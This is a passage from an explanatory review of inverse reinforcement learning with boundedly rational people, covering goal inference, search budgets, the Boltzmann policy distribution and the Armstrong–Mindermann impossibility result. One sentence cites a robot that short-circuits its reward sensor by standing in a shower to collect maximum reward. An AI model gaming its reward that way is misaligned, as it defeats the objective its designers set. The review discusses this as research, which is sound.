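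Neither succeeded completely. The researchers sorted the crossing states into ten types, by whether the participant was on the road and how close the cars were. Both rewards favoured moving forward over waiting in all ten, although participants waited more often in six. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the reward is distinct from the policy, and intuitively, someone who waits for a car to pass would rather be moving. But a fully trained SC-AIRL discriminator would have favoured waiting wherever the participant usually waits. The mismatch between the rewards and participants' behaviour may therefore partly reflect incomplete training, the small reward network or the added bonuses.

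The researchers treat the learned reward as a description of a participant within one environment. They don't apply it to other environments or claim that it shows what the participant really wanted. The games offer a partial check, because participants knew the scoring rules and, in the crossing game, were paid more for higher scores. A learned reward that ranked actions as the score does would be more convincing than two learned rewards that resemble each other, although some participants may have cared more about finishing the session quickly than about scoring well.

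### Foresight, anxiety and impulsivity

If the inferred depth reflects something real about people, it should relate to measures taken outside the game. Participants whose inferred depth varied more in the crossing game had lower anxiety scores, with a correlation of −0.295 (p = 0.033). Adjusting for game scores weakened the correlation to −0.225 (p = 0.108). The correlation also depended on how long the router trained. It was −0.002 in one shorter training run that stopped when the router's predictions ceased to improve.

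The second measure was the change in depth when a vehicle was near. On the highway, its correlation with motor impulsivity, the tendency to act without thinking, was 0.290 (p = 0.048), rising to 0.423 after the same adjustment (p = 0.003). In the crossing game, the correlation was negative and not significant (−0.175, p = 0.214). Kim and colleagues reconcile the two results by noting that the router typically moved towards shallower policies near cars in the crossing game and towards deeper ones on the highway, so more impulsive people showed a larger shift in the usual direction in both. That is possible, but it is a flexible interpretation of a result whose sign changed between games. The rankings of highway participants also differed quite a lot when training was repeated, with correlations of only 0.17 to 0.28 between runs.

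Results on simulated behaviour were more encouraging. When the researchers generated crossing data from the fitted models and refitted the router to those data, the router recovered the ranking of participants' depth shifts with a correlation of 0.90. This test kept the policies fixed, so it did not check whether the reward could be recovered. The researchers suggest testing the depth measure directly by putting people under time pressure and seeing whether their inferred depth falls.

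### Goals behind failed plans

Depth can also be part of a planner that actually searches. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models a person who searches for a while, follows the best partial plan she has found, and searches again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens. In one example, a maze has locked doors, single-use keys and three gems. A player picks up a key and uses it on the first door on the way to the blue gem. It becomes clear only then that the route has another door and that she should have collected two other keys first. She can no longer reach the blue gem, but anyone watching can tell that she wanted it.

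A noisy maximiser who wanted the blue gem would know that opening the door ruins her chances, so the model can only explain the move as a slip. A limited planner makes it for a reason, since it brought her closer to the gem and she hadn't looked beyond it. The model gives her a search budget, the number of positions she examines before she acts, which is random and averages about 38 with the settings in the main experiments. She is more likely to examine positions that look promising:

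$$P(\text{examine } s) \propto e^{-(c(s) + d(s,g))/T}$$

Here $c(s)$ is the cost of reaching position $s$, $d(s,g)$ is a rough estimate of the remaining distance to goal $g$, and $T$ sets how random the search is. In the maze, the estimate is the distance in a grid without walls, so moving toward a locked door can count as progress.

The observer infers the goal by keeping a set of guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. Guesses that predict the player's next move gain weight, and the others lose it. The observer extends a plan only when the player reaches its end, so it doesn't have to solve the whole maze for every possible goal in advance. This took an average of 0.86 seconds per move in the maze. A version of Bayesian IRL that tried to work out a policy for each goal took an average of 154 seconds per move and still didn't find a usable one.

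The new method models randomness in the plan rather than in each action, so detours lead to different inferences. In one example, the player sets off as if for the yellow gem, then turns back for a second key that she needs to reach the blue one. The new method then rates blue as the more likely goal, while Bayesian IRL still rates yellow higher because it models the player as a noisy maximiser and treats turning back as another random mistake.

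Eight people watched ten such paths and judged the player's goal as she moved. The correlation with their average judgements was 0.89 for the new method and 0.51 for Bayesian IRL, even though the researchers helped Bayesian IRL by showing it the paths in advance. As with Alice and Beth, this measures agreement with human observers, not accuracy. The researchers also tested both methods on simulated players with known goals, including some who planned exactly as the new method assumes. The new method was often better early on. After a quarter of the maze path, it ranked the true goal first in 74% of cases, compared with 44% for the assisted version of Bayesian IRL. After three quarters, the assisted version was ahead in all four test domains, by 80% to 74% in the maze. So part of the new method's advantage was in speed and early guesses.

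In a more interesting test, five people played 30 games each in two of the domains. Three quarters of the way through a game, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' method ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in a maze with three possible gems, and 73% of the time in a task of stacking lettered blocks to spell one of five words. Few studies in this field recover a human goal that has a known right answer. It was possible here because the method started with a short list of goals and the correct assumption that the player wanted exactly one of them. The method cannot infer that a player wanted an unlisted gem or was mainly interested in exploring the maze.

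### How much thinking went into a choice

We can also infer a person's search budget. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) starts from an example that the Boltzmann rule can't explain. Someone in a maze prefers an orange star to a blue one when both are easy to find. In a second maze, the route to the orange star isn't any longer but is harder to work out, and she goes to the blue star instead. The Boltzmann rule depends only on the values of the options, which haven't changed, so it predicts the same choice both times.

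Their model treats the budget $b$ as a hidden quantity that varies from one decision to the next, and averages over it:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_b P(b \mid \eta_i)\, \pi(a \mid s; R, b)$$

The parameter $\eta_i$ describes how much person or group $i$ tends to think. Computing the sum would be slow if each budget needed its own search, so Jacob and colleagues use "anytime" algorithms, which improve their answer step by step and can stop at any time. A search 20 steps deep passes through depths 1 to 19 on the way, so one run gives the predictions for every budget.

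Jacob and colleagues first tried this on simulated agents in mazes with five exits, each with its own reward. The agents searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps deep. The model recovered these depths almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. The Boltzmann model was a weak baseline, since guessing at random among four directions would be right 25% of the time. Because the recovered depths were so accurate, Jacob and colleagues suggest that the remaining errors came from the inferred rewards. Some errors must also be due to chance, since the agents acted partly at random. But if they are right, the model inferred the agents' search depth better than their rewards, even though it modeled their search procedure exactly. The paper doesn't measure how accurate the inferred rewards were.

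The gain in prediction nearly disappeared with people. In a communication game with 46,994 rounds, a speaker described one of three colours so that a listener could pick it out. The budget was the number of times the players reasoned about each other, as when a speaker calls a purple patch "blue" because another patch is also purplish. The model identified the intended colour 84.0% of the time when it estimated a budget for each level of skill, compared with 83.9% for a Boltzmann version. It was slightly less accurate, at 82.7% to 83.5%, when it estimated a budget for each level of difficulty. In chess, it predicted 44.2% of moves, compared with 43.8% for an established method that adjusts how players explore their options.

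The budgets were still informative. In the colour game, the weakest pairs were modelled as purely literal speakers and the stronger ones as sometimes thinking about the listener. In chess, the inferred budget rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per move. The link with time comes close to the time-pressure test that Kim and colleagues propose, but chess players choose their format, so those in slow games may differ from those in fast ones.

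The researchers could measure thinking this clearly with the chess model because they didn't have to infer what anyone wanted. They assumed that every player was trying to win, and they used about six million moves to learn how promising each position was before they estimated any budgets. Under that assumption, a parent who loses to a child on purpose would get a low budget estimate, as if they hardly thought ahead.

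## Cooking together in Overcooked: a probability distribution over whole policies

A planner with a short horizon can make the same mistake every time she returns to the same spot. People also repeat mistakes because of muscle memory, an old misunderstanding or habit, and an observer often can't tell which is the cause. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* models the repetition without assuming a particular cause.

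Laidlaw and Dragan start with a commuter who can walk to work by three routes. Her reward is 4 for route A, 5 for route B, which is the shortest, and 1 for route C. She takes A four days in a row. With β = 1, the Boltzmann rule gives B a 72% probability on the first day and the same probability on the fifth, because it treats each walk as an independent draw. Their own model gives A a 73% probability on the fifth day.

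This comparison assumes that the observer knows what the routes are worth. An observer who didn't know could use the Boltzmann rule to infer that she likes A, and would then predict A too.

### Choosing a habit once

The Boltzmann policy distribution applies the exponential rule to policies instead of routes. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy π, then

$$p(\pi) \propto e^{\beta J(\pi)}$$

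The person picks a policy at random, with better policies more likely, and then follows it. The observer uses $p(\pi)$ as a prior and updates it by Bayes' rule after each action. To predict the next action, the observer averages over the policies that remain plausible:

$$P(a_t \mid s_t, \text{history}) = \int \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\; p(\pi \mid \text{history})\; d\pi$$

Suppose the commuter can have only two habits, each of which follows its own route 90% of the time and the other route 10% of the time. The A habit earns an average of 4.1 units per walk and the B habit 4.9. With β at about 1.4, the prior odds are 3 to 1 against the A habit, and the observer predicts a 30% chance that the commuter takes route A on the first day. A walk by A is nine times as probable under the A habit as under the B habit, so one such walk changes the odds to 3 to 1 in favour of the A habit. After four, the odds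 are $9^4/3$, or 2,187 to 1, and the observer predicts a 90% chance of route A on the fifth day. That chance can't go any higher, because even someone with the A habit takes B one day in ten.

The ordinary Boltzmann rule can't learn in this way because it is equivalent to a prior that puts all its probability on one policy, in which the commuter takes B on 72% of days, A on 27% and C on 1%. Observing more walks can't change such a prior.

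The full model assigns probability to every possible mixture of the three routes. With β = 1, $J$ as the average reward per walk and equal prior weight on all mixtures, it gives B 46%, A 35% and C 19% on the first day. This forecast is vaguer than the Boltzmann rule's because it spreads probability over many mediocre mixtures. After four walks by A, the same calculation gives the 73% in Laidlaw and Dragan's example.

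### How strong a habit to expect

The equal weighting is an assumption, and the researchers made it adjustable. Their base measure, which weights policies before the reward is taken into account, draws the action probabilities in each state independently from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities. Its concentration parameter α sets how consistent people are assumed to be. With α = 1, all mixtures of actions are equally likely. Smaller values give more weight to policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state, and larger values give more weight to policies that vary.

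With α = 0.2, the value used in most of the experiments, the four walks by A raise its chance on the fifth day to about 92% instead of 73%. By choosing α, the observer therefore decides in advance how strongly repetition counts as evidence. Laidlaw and Dragan also say that people tend to take similar actions in similar states, but the base measure treats every state separately. Until the reward is taken into account, a right turn at one corner is no evidence about what the commuter will do at the next.

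They cite psychological research on how stable people's behaviour is to defend the assumption of consistency. They also assume, as the ordinary Boltzmann model does, that people are close to optimal with high probability. If a commuter always took route C, both models would give that choice a low probability on the first few days, though the policy distribution would adjust.

### Computing the distribution

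A policy specifies a probability for each action in every state, so outside toy examples nobody can list all the policies and add up their weights. Laidlaw and Dragan instead trained a neural network to generate policies. The network takes the current state and a latent vector $z$ (a list of random numbers) and outputs action probabilities. Each draw of $z$, kept fixed while the state changes, gives a different person's policy.

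In a small grid world, a walker goes back and forth around an obstacle to fetch apples from a tree. The researchers gave the network a latent vector of two numbers. After training, one number controlled the walker's route around the obstacle on the way to the tree and the other controlled its route back, though the researchers had not specified this split.

To make the generated policies follow the right distribution, training maximises

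$$E_{\pi \sim q}[\beta J(\pi)] + H(q)$$

where $q$ is the distribution of policies the network currently produces and $H(q)$ is its entropy, which measures how varied they are. Reinforcement learning can improve the first term. Without the second, the network could ignore $z$ and always produce the single best policy.

The entropy is hard to calculate, because it depends on the probability of each policy among all those the network might generate. The researchers estimated it with a discriminator, a network similar to the one in adversarial IRL, but trained without any human behaviour. It learns to give high scores to policies from the generator and low scores to policies from the base measure. A perfectly trained discriminator gives policy π the score

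$$d(\pi) = \log \frac{q(\pi)}{p_{\text{base}}(\pi)}$$

A high score means that the generator produces such policies too often compared with the base measure. The average of these scores equals the negative entropy plus a constant, so the generator can be trained to maximise $\beta J(\pi) - d(\pi)$. The discriminator received only ten states and actions from each policy, because with more it could distinguish the two sources too easily and training became unstable. The generator's distribution is therefore an approximation of the one in the formula.

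To predict a particular person, the observer has to work out which values of $z$ fit her actions so far. Laidlaw and Dragan tried two methods. The first, variational inference, keeps an explicit estimate of $z$, with an independent bell curve for each number in $z$, and adjusts it after every action. This can't represent a case in which two quite different habits both fit. For the second method, they drew 50,000 policies from the generator and recorded a game with each. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next action from everything the player had done before, without explicitly estimating $z$.

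### Predicting players from their first few moves

Overcooked is a video game in which two players share a kitchen, cook soup and deliver it. The researchers used recordings of pairs of people playing games of about three minutes in one of three kitchen layouts. At each step, the models predicted a player's next action from the game so far.

Neither the Boltzmann model nor a policy trained to play well with a copy of itself predicted better than random guessing in any of the three kitchens. The policy distribution with the transformer did nearly as well as behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, which was trained on a separate set of human games. Variational inference did worse than the transformer.

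Training the policy distribution took about 50 million simulated steps. It required no human games, but it needed the reward function and a simulator of the kitchen. This is a good tradeoff when human data is scarce and the rules of the task are known, as they are in a video game.

The comparison put the Boltzmann model at a disadvantage because Laidlaw and Dragan did not fit β to human play. They set it to 10 for both models because smaller values produced players who scored almost nothing. At β = 0 the Boltzmann model is the same as random guessing, so with a fitted β it could have done at least as well as chance on the games used to fit it. The model would still have been unable to learn a player's habits during a game.

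Most of the players' actions were also "stay", or doing nothing, so a model could score well just by predicting inaction, as on the highway. The researchers checked this with a version that had no information about the reward and started from random policies. Its predictions at first seemed about as good as the full model's, but it did poorly once they removed the "stay" actions. On the remaining actions, the Boltzmann model improved but was still worse than the full model, while behaviour cloning was slightly more accurate than the full model. So information about the reward did help predict what players did when they moved, but the overall comparison exaggerates how well the model captured their behaviour.

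The evidence for consistency is stronger. For each kitchen, Laidlaw and Dragan show a player who made the same poor move each of the several times they returned to the same situation. The policy distribution came to predict that move, while the Boltzmann model kept predicting a different one. These are selected examples, but the overall results agree with them. In all three kitchens, the transformer predicted people better with α = 0.2 than with α = 1.

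One experiment raises doubts about how the transformer achieved its accuracy. When the researchers reduced the latent vector from 1,000 numbers to 100, the transformer predicted people just as well. They then searched directly for the values of $z$ that best fitted the human games, but even these did not predict people as well as the transformer did. They suggest the transformer may simply be good at predicting behaviour unlike its training data. If so, its success doesn't show that the generator could produce people's actual policies, which would matter to anyone who wanted to infer rewards from the model.

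### A robot cook and its simulated partner

Laidlaw and Dragan also used the models to train robot cooks. During training, each robot played with simulated people from one of the models. The researchers then tested it with a different simulated partner, which they had trained to imitate a separate set of human games.

Robots that trained with the policy distribution scored higher than those that trained with the Boltzmann model in all three kitchens. Their scores were close to those of robots that trained with an imitation of human players, but did not always match them.

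Robots that could take their partner's earlier actions into account performed about as well as robots without memory, although memory should have let them adapt to their partner's habits. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that policies with memory may be harder to train. The test may also have given these robots little to adapt to, because their partner was a single policy fitted to many people and did not represent the range of habits found among real people. Earlier research had found that scores with this kind of partner correlated well with scores with people, but these robots never played with people.

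### From a known reward to an unknown one

In all of these experiments the model knew the reward, so they don't show whether it can discover what someone wants. Laidlaw and Dragan expect that a better model of behaviour would lead to better reward inference and leave the test to future work. The step is simple to write down. For each candidate reward $R$, the probability of the recorded behaviour is

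$$P(D \mid R) = \int \left[\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right] p(\pi \mid R)\; d\pi$$

and Bayes' rule does the rest. It would be expensive, because each candidate reward has its own distribution over policies. Comparing ten rewards by the method above would mean training ten generators.

An observer can also learn much less from the same walks under this formula than under the Boltzmann rule. Suppose the commuter's observer knows that C is worth 1 unit, but not whether A is worth 5 and B 4, or the other way round. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, each walk by A multiplies the odds that she prefers A by $e$, so four walks multiply them by 55. Under the policy distribution, with the same β and all mixtures equally weighted beforehand, four walks multiply them by only 1.8.

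Further walks cannot raise that figure above $e$ (about 2.7). For any policy, the average reward under the two hypotheses differs by at most 1 unit, so the policy's prior probability differs by a factor of at most $e$. Once the observer knows which policy A follows, more walks add no evidence. A thousand walks by A are then no stronger evidence of a preference than one walk under the Boltzmann rule, because she made only one choice.

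Lowering β only delays the false conclusion that someone acting from habit prefers what she always does, whereas the policy distribution limits how confident the observer can become. But if she does prefer A, the observer can't become confident of that either. The limit would be much higher with β = 10 and a return that sums rewards over a long game, perhaps too high to matter. An observer can exceed the limit by watching several people with the same objective, since each chooses a policy separately.

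There appears to be no published test of reward inference with this model. Lerner planned to compare it with state-dependent rationality at predicting Overcooked players, but did not run the comparison. Lerner also planned a useful check on inferred rewards, which was to train a new policy on each one and score it by the real rules of the game. The check would have covered only Lerner's own model and the ordinary Boltzmann model. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) group Laidlaw and Dragan's model with those that assume noisy optimality in *Supervised Reward Inference*. Their own method trains a network on behaviour from tasks with known rewards, so they do not need to choose a model of the person.

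### People who are still learning

Someone who has just moved to a city may take route A only because she hasn't discovered route B yet. Suppose she takes A for ten days, then finds B and takes it every day after that. In the example with two habits, the first ten walks raise the odds of the A habit to more than a billion to one. The observer then wrongly predicts A for the next ten days, because it takes ten walks along B to cancel out the first ten.

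*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) points out that earlier methods, including Laidlaw and Dragan's, assume that a person's policy stays the same. Its example of a changing policy is someone who tries many kinds of film before deciding she likes thrillers most. In the paper's model, the true reward is fixed, but the person has to learn it from experience. The observer sees her actions but not the rewards she receives.

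What the observer can recover depends on how she learns. If she is a "no-regret" learner, the average reward she loses per choice shrinks towards zero as she makes more choices. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer can then do well by assuming that her latest action is the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and there is only one state, an observer who follows this rule copies her one step late, so he loses at most 1 unit more than she does in total. With many states, the extra loss is at most 1 unit per state.

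However, the rule does not identify any of her other preferences, and they prove that no method can do better in general. A person who takes A from the start and never tries another route may like A and dislike the rest, or she may like all the routes equally. She has no regret and behaves identically in both cases, so an observer who guesses correctly in one will be wrong in the other, however long he watches.

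The full reward is recoverable from someone who keeps making informative mistakes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues model her as choosing by the Boltzmann rule according to her current estimate of the reward, which becomes more accurate over time. The observer counts how often she has taken each action, treats these frequencies as her policy and computes

$$R_t(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log p_t(a) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{a'} \log p_t(a')\right)$$

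where $p_t(a)$ is the share of choices that went to action $a$ and $n$ is the number of actions. This is the inversion formula for a single choice, with the average reward set to zero.

Suppose B is worth 1 unit more than A and β = 1. For her first 100 walks, the commuter thinks the routes are equally good and takes each half the time. After that, she knows their true values and takes B 73% of the time. If her walks match these percentages, the formula gives B an advantage of 0.47 after 200 walks, 0.89 after 1,000 and 0.99 after 10,000. The estimate approaches the true value of 1 because the first 100 walks make up a shrinking share of the record.

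The theorem bounds the observer's error by the sum of two terms, one from the randomness of the learner's choices and one from her own errors about the reward. If her accumulated error grows with the square root of time, the observer's does too, apart from a logarithmic factor, so his average error tends to zero. With many states, a similar result holds for the long-run value of each action instead of its immediate reward. Both bounds become loose when she rarely takes some action, and they count errors only after she has tried every action at least once. The observer also has to know β. The paper contains no experiments, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their Boltzmann learner eventually has to know the reward perfectly, which is a demanding assumption about people.

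Laidlaw and Dragan's commuter fits neither kind of learner. If she always takes A, she loses 1 unit a day compared with B, so her total loss grows in proportion to time. She also never approaches the Boltzmann policy, under which she would take B on most days. An observer who assumed she was learning would conclude that A is best, no matter how many years she kept missing the shorter route. The theorems apply only if her mistakes eventually disappear, while the policy distribution requires them to stay the same.

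A game of Overcooked may contain both kinds of mistake. A player might always take the long way round a counter while she is still learning how her partner works. Lerner notes a similar weakness in state-dependent rationality, which treats each game as independent evidence about a player even though she may improve between games or during one. If players kept to one policy, Laidlaw and Dragan's predictions should generally have become more accurate as a game went on. Their accuracy figures are averages over whole games, so they don't show whether this happened.

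## An impossibility result: behaviour alone does not fix the objective

An observer can't tell whether a cook who takes the long way round a counter is acting from habit or still learning without some assumption about how she plans. The models in the previous sections fix that assumption in advance or choose it from a few candidates. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that if the observer tries to learn how a person plans from behaviour too, any behaviour is compatible with every possible reward function. They also argued that a preference for simple explanations doesn't solve the problem.

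### Any reward can explain any behaviour

Suppose the office worker drinks coffee every morning and tea every afternoon. Her situation has two states, morning and afternoon, with the same two actions in each. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows the person's complete policy, so that watching her for longer would teach him nothing. In their notation, a planner $p$ and a reward $R$ together explain the policy π if

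$$p(R) = \pi$$

Their theorem is that for every policy π and every reward $R$, some planner returns π when given $R$. The proof uses the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. They add that any planner capable of producing π does so for at least one reward. Behaviour therefore rules out no rewards, and it rules out only those planners that could not produce π for any reward.

The same problem appears in the Bayesian calculation. To judge how well a reward explains her policy, the observer has to average over planners:

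$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\, P(p)$$

He can't do this without $P(p)$, a prior over planners. Suppose he tries to stay neutral by treating all planners as equally likely. He considers four possible rewards, according to which drink she prefers at each time of day, and there are four possible policies. A planner assigns a policy to each reward, so there are $4^4 = 256$ planners. Whatever she prefers, 64 of them lead to coffee in the morning and tea in the afternoon. Her behaviour therefore has a probability of 1/4 under every reward, and he learns nothing about her tastes from it. He does learn that 81 of the planners are wrong, because they never lead to this policy.

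### At least half of the worst possible loss

If an observer can't identify a person's reward, there is a limit to how well any policy is guaranteed to serve her. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, had already proved such a limit for robots with faulty reward sensors. In one of their examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor, which then reports the maximum reward. If the sensor could be wrong in any way, the robot can't tell whether showers are good or its sensor is broken. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result to an observer who relies on a person's behaviour, which may be misguided, instead of a sensor.

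The proof pairs each reward $R$ with its negative, $-R$. A policy that collects a total of $V$ under $R$ collects $-V$ under $-R$. Let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can collect under $R$. The policy's regret is $M - V$ if the true reward is $R$, and $V - m$ if it is $-R$. These add up to $M - m$ for every policy, so at least one of them is half of $M - m$ or more. Taking the $R$ with the widest gap between best and worst gives

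$$\max_R \text{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\geq\; \frac{1}{2} \max_{\pi', R} \text{Reg}(\pi', R)$$

Suppose an assistant pours the office worker's two daily drinks, and each is worth 1 unit to her if it is the one she prefers and −1 if it isn't. The best day is worth 2 and the worst −2, so the largest possible regret is 4. An assistant that copies her habits has no regret if they reflect her tastes, but a regret of 4 if they are the exact opposite. One that tosses a coin for each drink has an average regret of 2 whatever she wants, and no policy can guarantee less. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a similar case, in which a robot can move between two states but doesn't know which one carries reward. It can do no better than alternate, which loses half of the attainable value.

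This is a worst-case bound and does not give the probability of the worst case. An observer whose prior makes it unlikely that people choose drinks they dislike can expect to do much better than a coin flip.

### More environments and more computing power

Swapping the coffee machine and the kettle could distinguish a preference for coffee from a preference for the left corridor because we knew the planner. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that when the planner is known to be a noisy maximiser, behaviour leaves only the shaping ambiguity unresolved.

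If her planner is unknown, the swap doesn't show what she wants. If she follows the machine to its new place, she may love coffee and be good at getting what she wants, or she may hate it and always choose the drink she likes least. The two explanations predict the same action in every possible office, because reversing both the reward and the planner's response to it leaves her behaviour unchanged. Even if observing her in several environments shows that she is not a noisy maximiser, it can't show which other planner to assume.

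In a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano thought that finding a reasonable approximation to what a person wants would remain a wide-open problem even with unlimited computation and a table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. He made an exception for narrow domains in which people act nearly rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. His example is driving from one place to another, and the Google Maps results fit it. He doubted that the same approach would work for designing a city or running a company.

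### Three ways to explain coffee and tea

Armstrong and Mindermann constructed three explanations that fit any policy and are useless to anyone who wants to help. For the office worker, they are:

| Planner | Coffee, morning | Tea, morning | Coffee, afternoon | Tea, afternoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: has coffee then tea, whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
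| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The numbers are the rewards. With the indifferent planner, she wants nothing, so no drink is better for her than any other. With the greedy planner, she wants to do exactly what she does, so she never makes a mistake and the best assistant would choose whatever she would. With the anti-greedy planner, every drink she has chosen was a mistake, and the assistant should bring tea in the morning and coffee in the afternoon. All three fit her behaviour as well as a more ordinary explanation does, such as that she likes coffee all day but thinks it would keep her awake if she drank it after lunch.

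Restricting the form of the reward rules out some of these explanations but does not solve the problem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* mentions the assumption that rewards depend on the state but not on the action. Under this assumption there can be no reward for choosing coffee, which excludes the greedy and anti-greedy explanations as written in the table. The indifferent planner remains possible, and so does the negative of the correct explanation. The excluded rewards would also become possible again if the state included her last action.

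### Why simplicity does not exclude them

When many theories fit the data, scientists prefer the simpler ones. This preference, known as Occam's razor, seems to count against a planner with a complete list of someone's actions built into it. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, $K$, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the object.

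Anyone with a planner and a reward can compute the policy by applying one to the other, which takes only a short piece of extra code. Anyone with the policy can build the indifferent explanation by adding a planner that returns it and a reward of zero, and this is also short. If the two pieces of code take $c_1$ and $c_2$ bits, then for every planner and reward that explain the policy,

$$K(\text{indifferent}, 0) \;\leq\; K(\pi) + c_2 \;\leq\; K(p, R) + c_1 + c_2$$

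Suppose the shortest program for someone's behaviour is a million bits long, $c_1$ is 50 and $c_2$ is 100. The indifferent explanation then takes at most 1,000,100 bits, and no explanation can take fewer than 999,950. By the same reasoning, the greedy and anti-greedy explanations are also close to the minimum.

Negating both the planner and the reward also takes little code, so even if a search for simple explanations found the right pair, the negated pair would be about the same length.

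These results depend on the programming language, because changing it can alter the program lengths by an arbitrarily large constant. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that in some contrived language, the program for the right explanation would be a single "0". They therefore limit the claim to "reasonable" languages, in which the few operations they need are short. Ordinary languages meet this condition, since finding the action with the highest reward takes one loop, but "reasonable" has no settled definition. A designer could make sensible explanations short by giving the language single symbols for things like temptation and forgetfulness, but would then be supplying the assumption that the observer was missing.

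Other measures of simplicity don't help much. Counting running time as well as length doesn't penalise the indifferent planner, which takes no longer to run than the policy. Choosing the simplest reward gives the zero reward, and choosing the simplest planner gives the greedy one. Some people suggested to Armstrong and Mindermann that the planner and the reward should be about equally complex. This requirement excludes all three explanations in the table, but an observer could still combine them, for example by treating the office worker as indifferent in the morning and greedy in the afternoon.

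### Are sensible explanations longer?

The results so far show that the useless explanations are close to the shortest possible, but even small differences in length can greatly affect plausibility. A standard prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, so an explanation ten bits longer than another starts out about 1,000 times less plausible. The useless explanations are therefore more plausible than the sensible one only if they are shorter. Armstrong and Mindermann believe they are, but call this an informal conjecture and support it with three arguments.

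They first argue that describing human irrationality takes a lot of information. In an experiment by Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods. Beyond mentioning this bias, an explanation has to specify how strong it is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

They also argue that a sensible explanation involves choices that the behaviour doesn't settle. In one study they cite, Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about which answer to a puzzle about gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An explanation of someone's behaviour would therefore contain information about the person explaining it.

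Finally, philosophers and economists have looked for a simple way to get from behaviour to preferences for a long time without finding one.

These arguments do not rule out that a sensible explanation, though very complex, is still the shortest way to produce the behaviour. This may be so if the behaviour really does come from wants, beliefs and lapses. Suppose that liking coffee and worrying about sleep account for thousands of the office worker's choices, such as ordering decaf after dinner or skipping the espresso on an evening flight. A program that contains these two facts may be much shorter than one that lists the choices. To reproduce her policy, the indifferent planner would have to include that shorter program plus the code that wraps it, so it would be slightly longer than the sensible explanation. The failure to find a simple theory is weak evidence against this possibility, because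 no general method can find the shortest program for anything as complicated as a person.

One reply is that a sensible explanation, unlike the policy, determines which of her actions are mistakes and how bad each one is for her. The explanation must then be at least as long as the shortest program that produces both her policy and this list of mistakes. But the list might add only a few bits. If the shortest program for her behaviour already has separate parts for what she wants and the mistakes she makes, the observer only has to indicate which part is which. Whether the program has these separate parts depends on how brains produce behaviour. Christiano is pessimistic about this. He describes human decisions as the product of a messy set of interacting processes, and thinks the most likely principled answer to what the brain optimises is reproductive success, which is not what anyone trying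 to help a person is looking for.

If the argument from length worked without the conjecture, it would also count against using simplicity in physics. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, and they don't give up on simplicity just because they could instead propose a "law" that lists everything that happens. An engineer can safely use either of two physical theories that agree about every possible experiment. Preferences are different, because the real explanation of a person's behaviour and its negative also agree about every possible experiment but imply opposite actions for an assistant. The right explanation might be a few bits shorter, but a change of language could easily reverse so small a difference. The conjecture about sensible explanations is unproven, but simplicity would still be a fragile basis for deciding whether to bring someone coffee or keep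 it away from her.

### Assumptions about what counts as a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions about which rewards are more likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that observation alone can't supply them. Even a simple assumption can have a large effect. If the observer starts with equal odds on the four rewards and assumes that at each time of day there is a 90% chance that the office worker's habit matches her taste, he ends up 81% confident that she prefers coffee in the morning and tea in the afternoon, and only 1% confident of the reverse. If he had assumed 10%, the two figures would swap.

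People manage to judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree, as most of the judges did about why Alice went into the doughnut store. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to people too, so they must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation. They hope that a few such assumptions, together with enough data, would determine the rest. (Researchers have tried some practical ones, such as that the planner is close to a noisy maximiser.)

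Christiano had reached a similar conclusion by asking what IRL adds to imitation. To do better than the person it learns from, a machine needs a model of her errors, which specifies which parts of her behaviour to discard. "The error model isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair," he wrote. Training such a model to be more accurate doesn't help, because accuracy doesn't separate good decisions from bad ones.

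The essay *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* relates this to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we treat things as having beliefs and desires because it helps us predict them. The essay describes a separate "preference stance", which we take to find out what someone wants so that we can satisfy it.

Armstrong and Mindermann call their result an instance of David Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. The comparison fits only part of the problem. Whether the office worker enjoys coffee seems to be a fact about her, even if her behaviour doesn't reveal it, and science often deals with facts that the available evidence leaves open. Hume's point applies when someone knows all the facts about her and still has to decide what to count as her objective. Alice planned to eat at the café and then chose the doughnut, and a complete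 explanation of both would not determine whether a friend should support the plan or the choice.

### Words, and the workings of the mind

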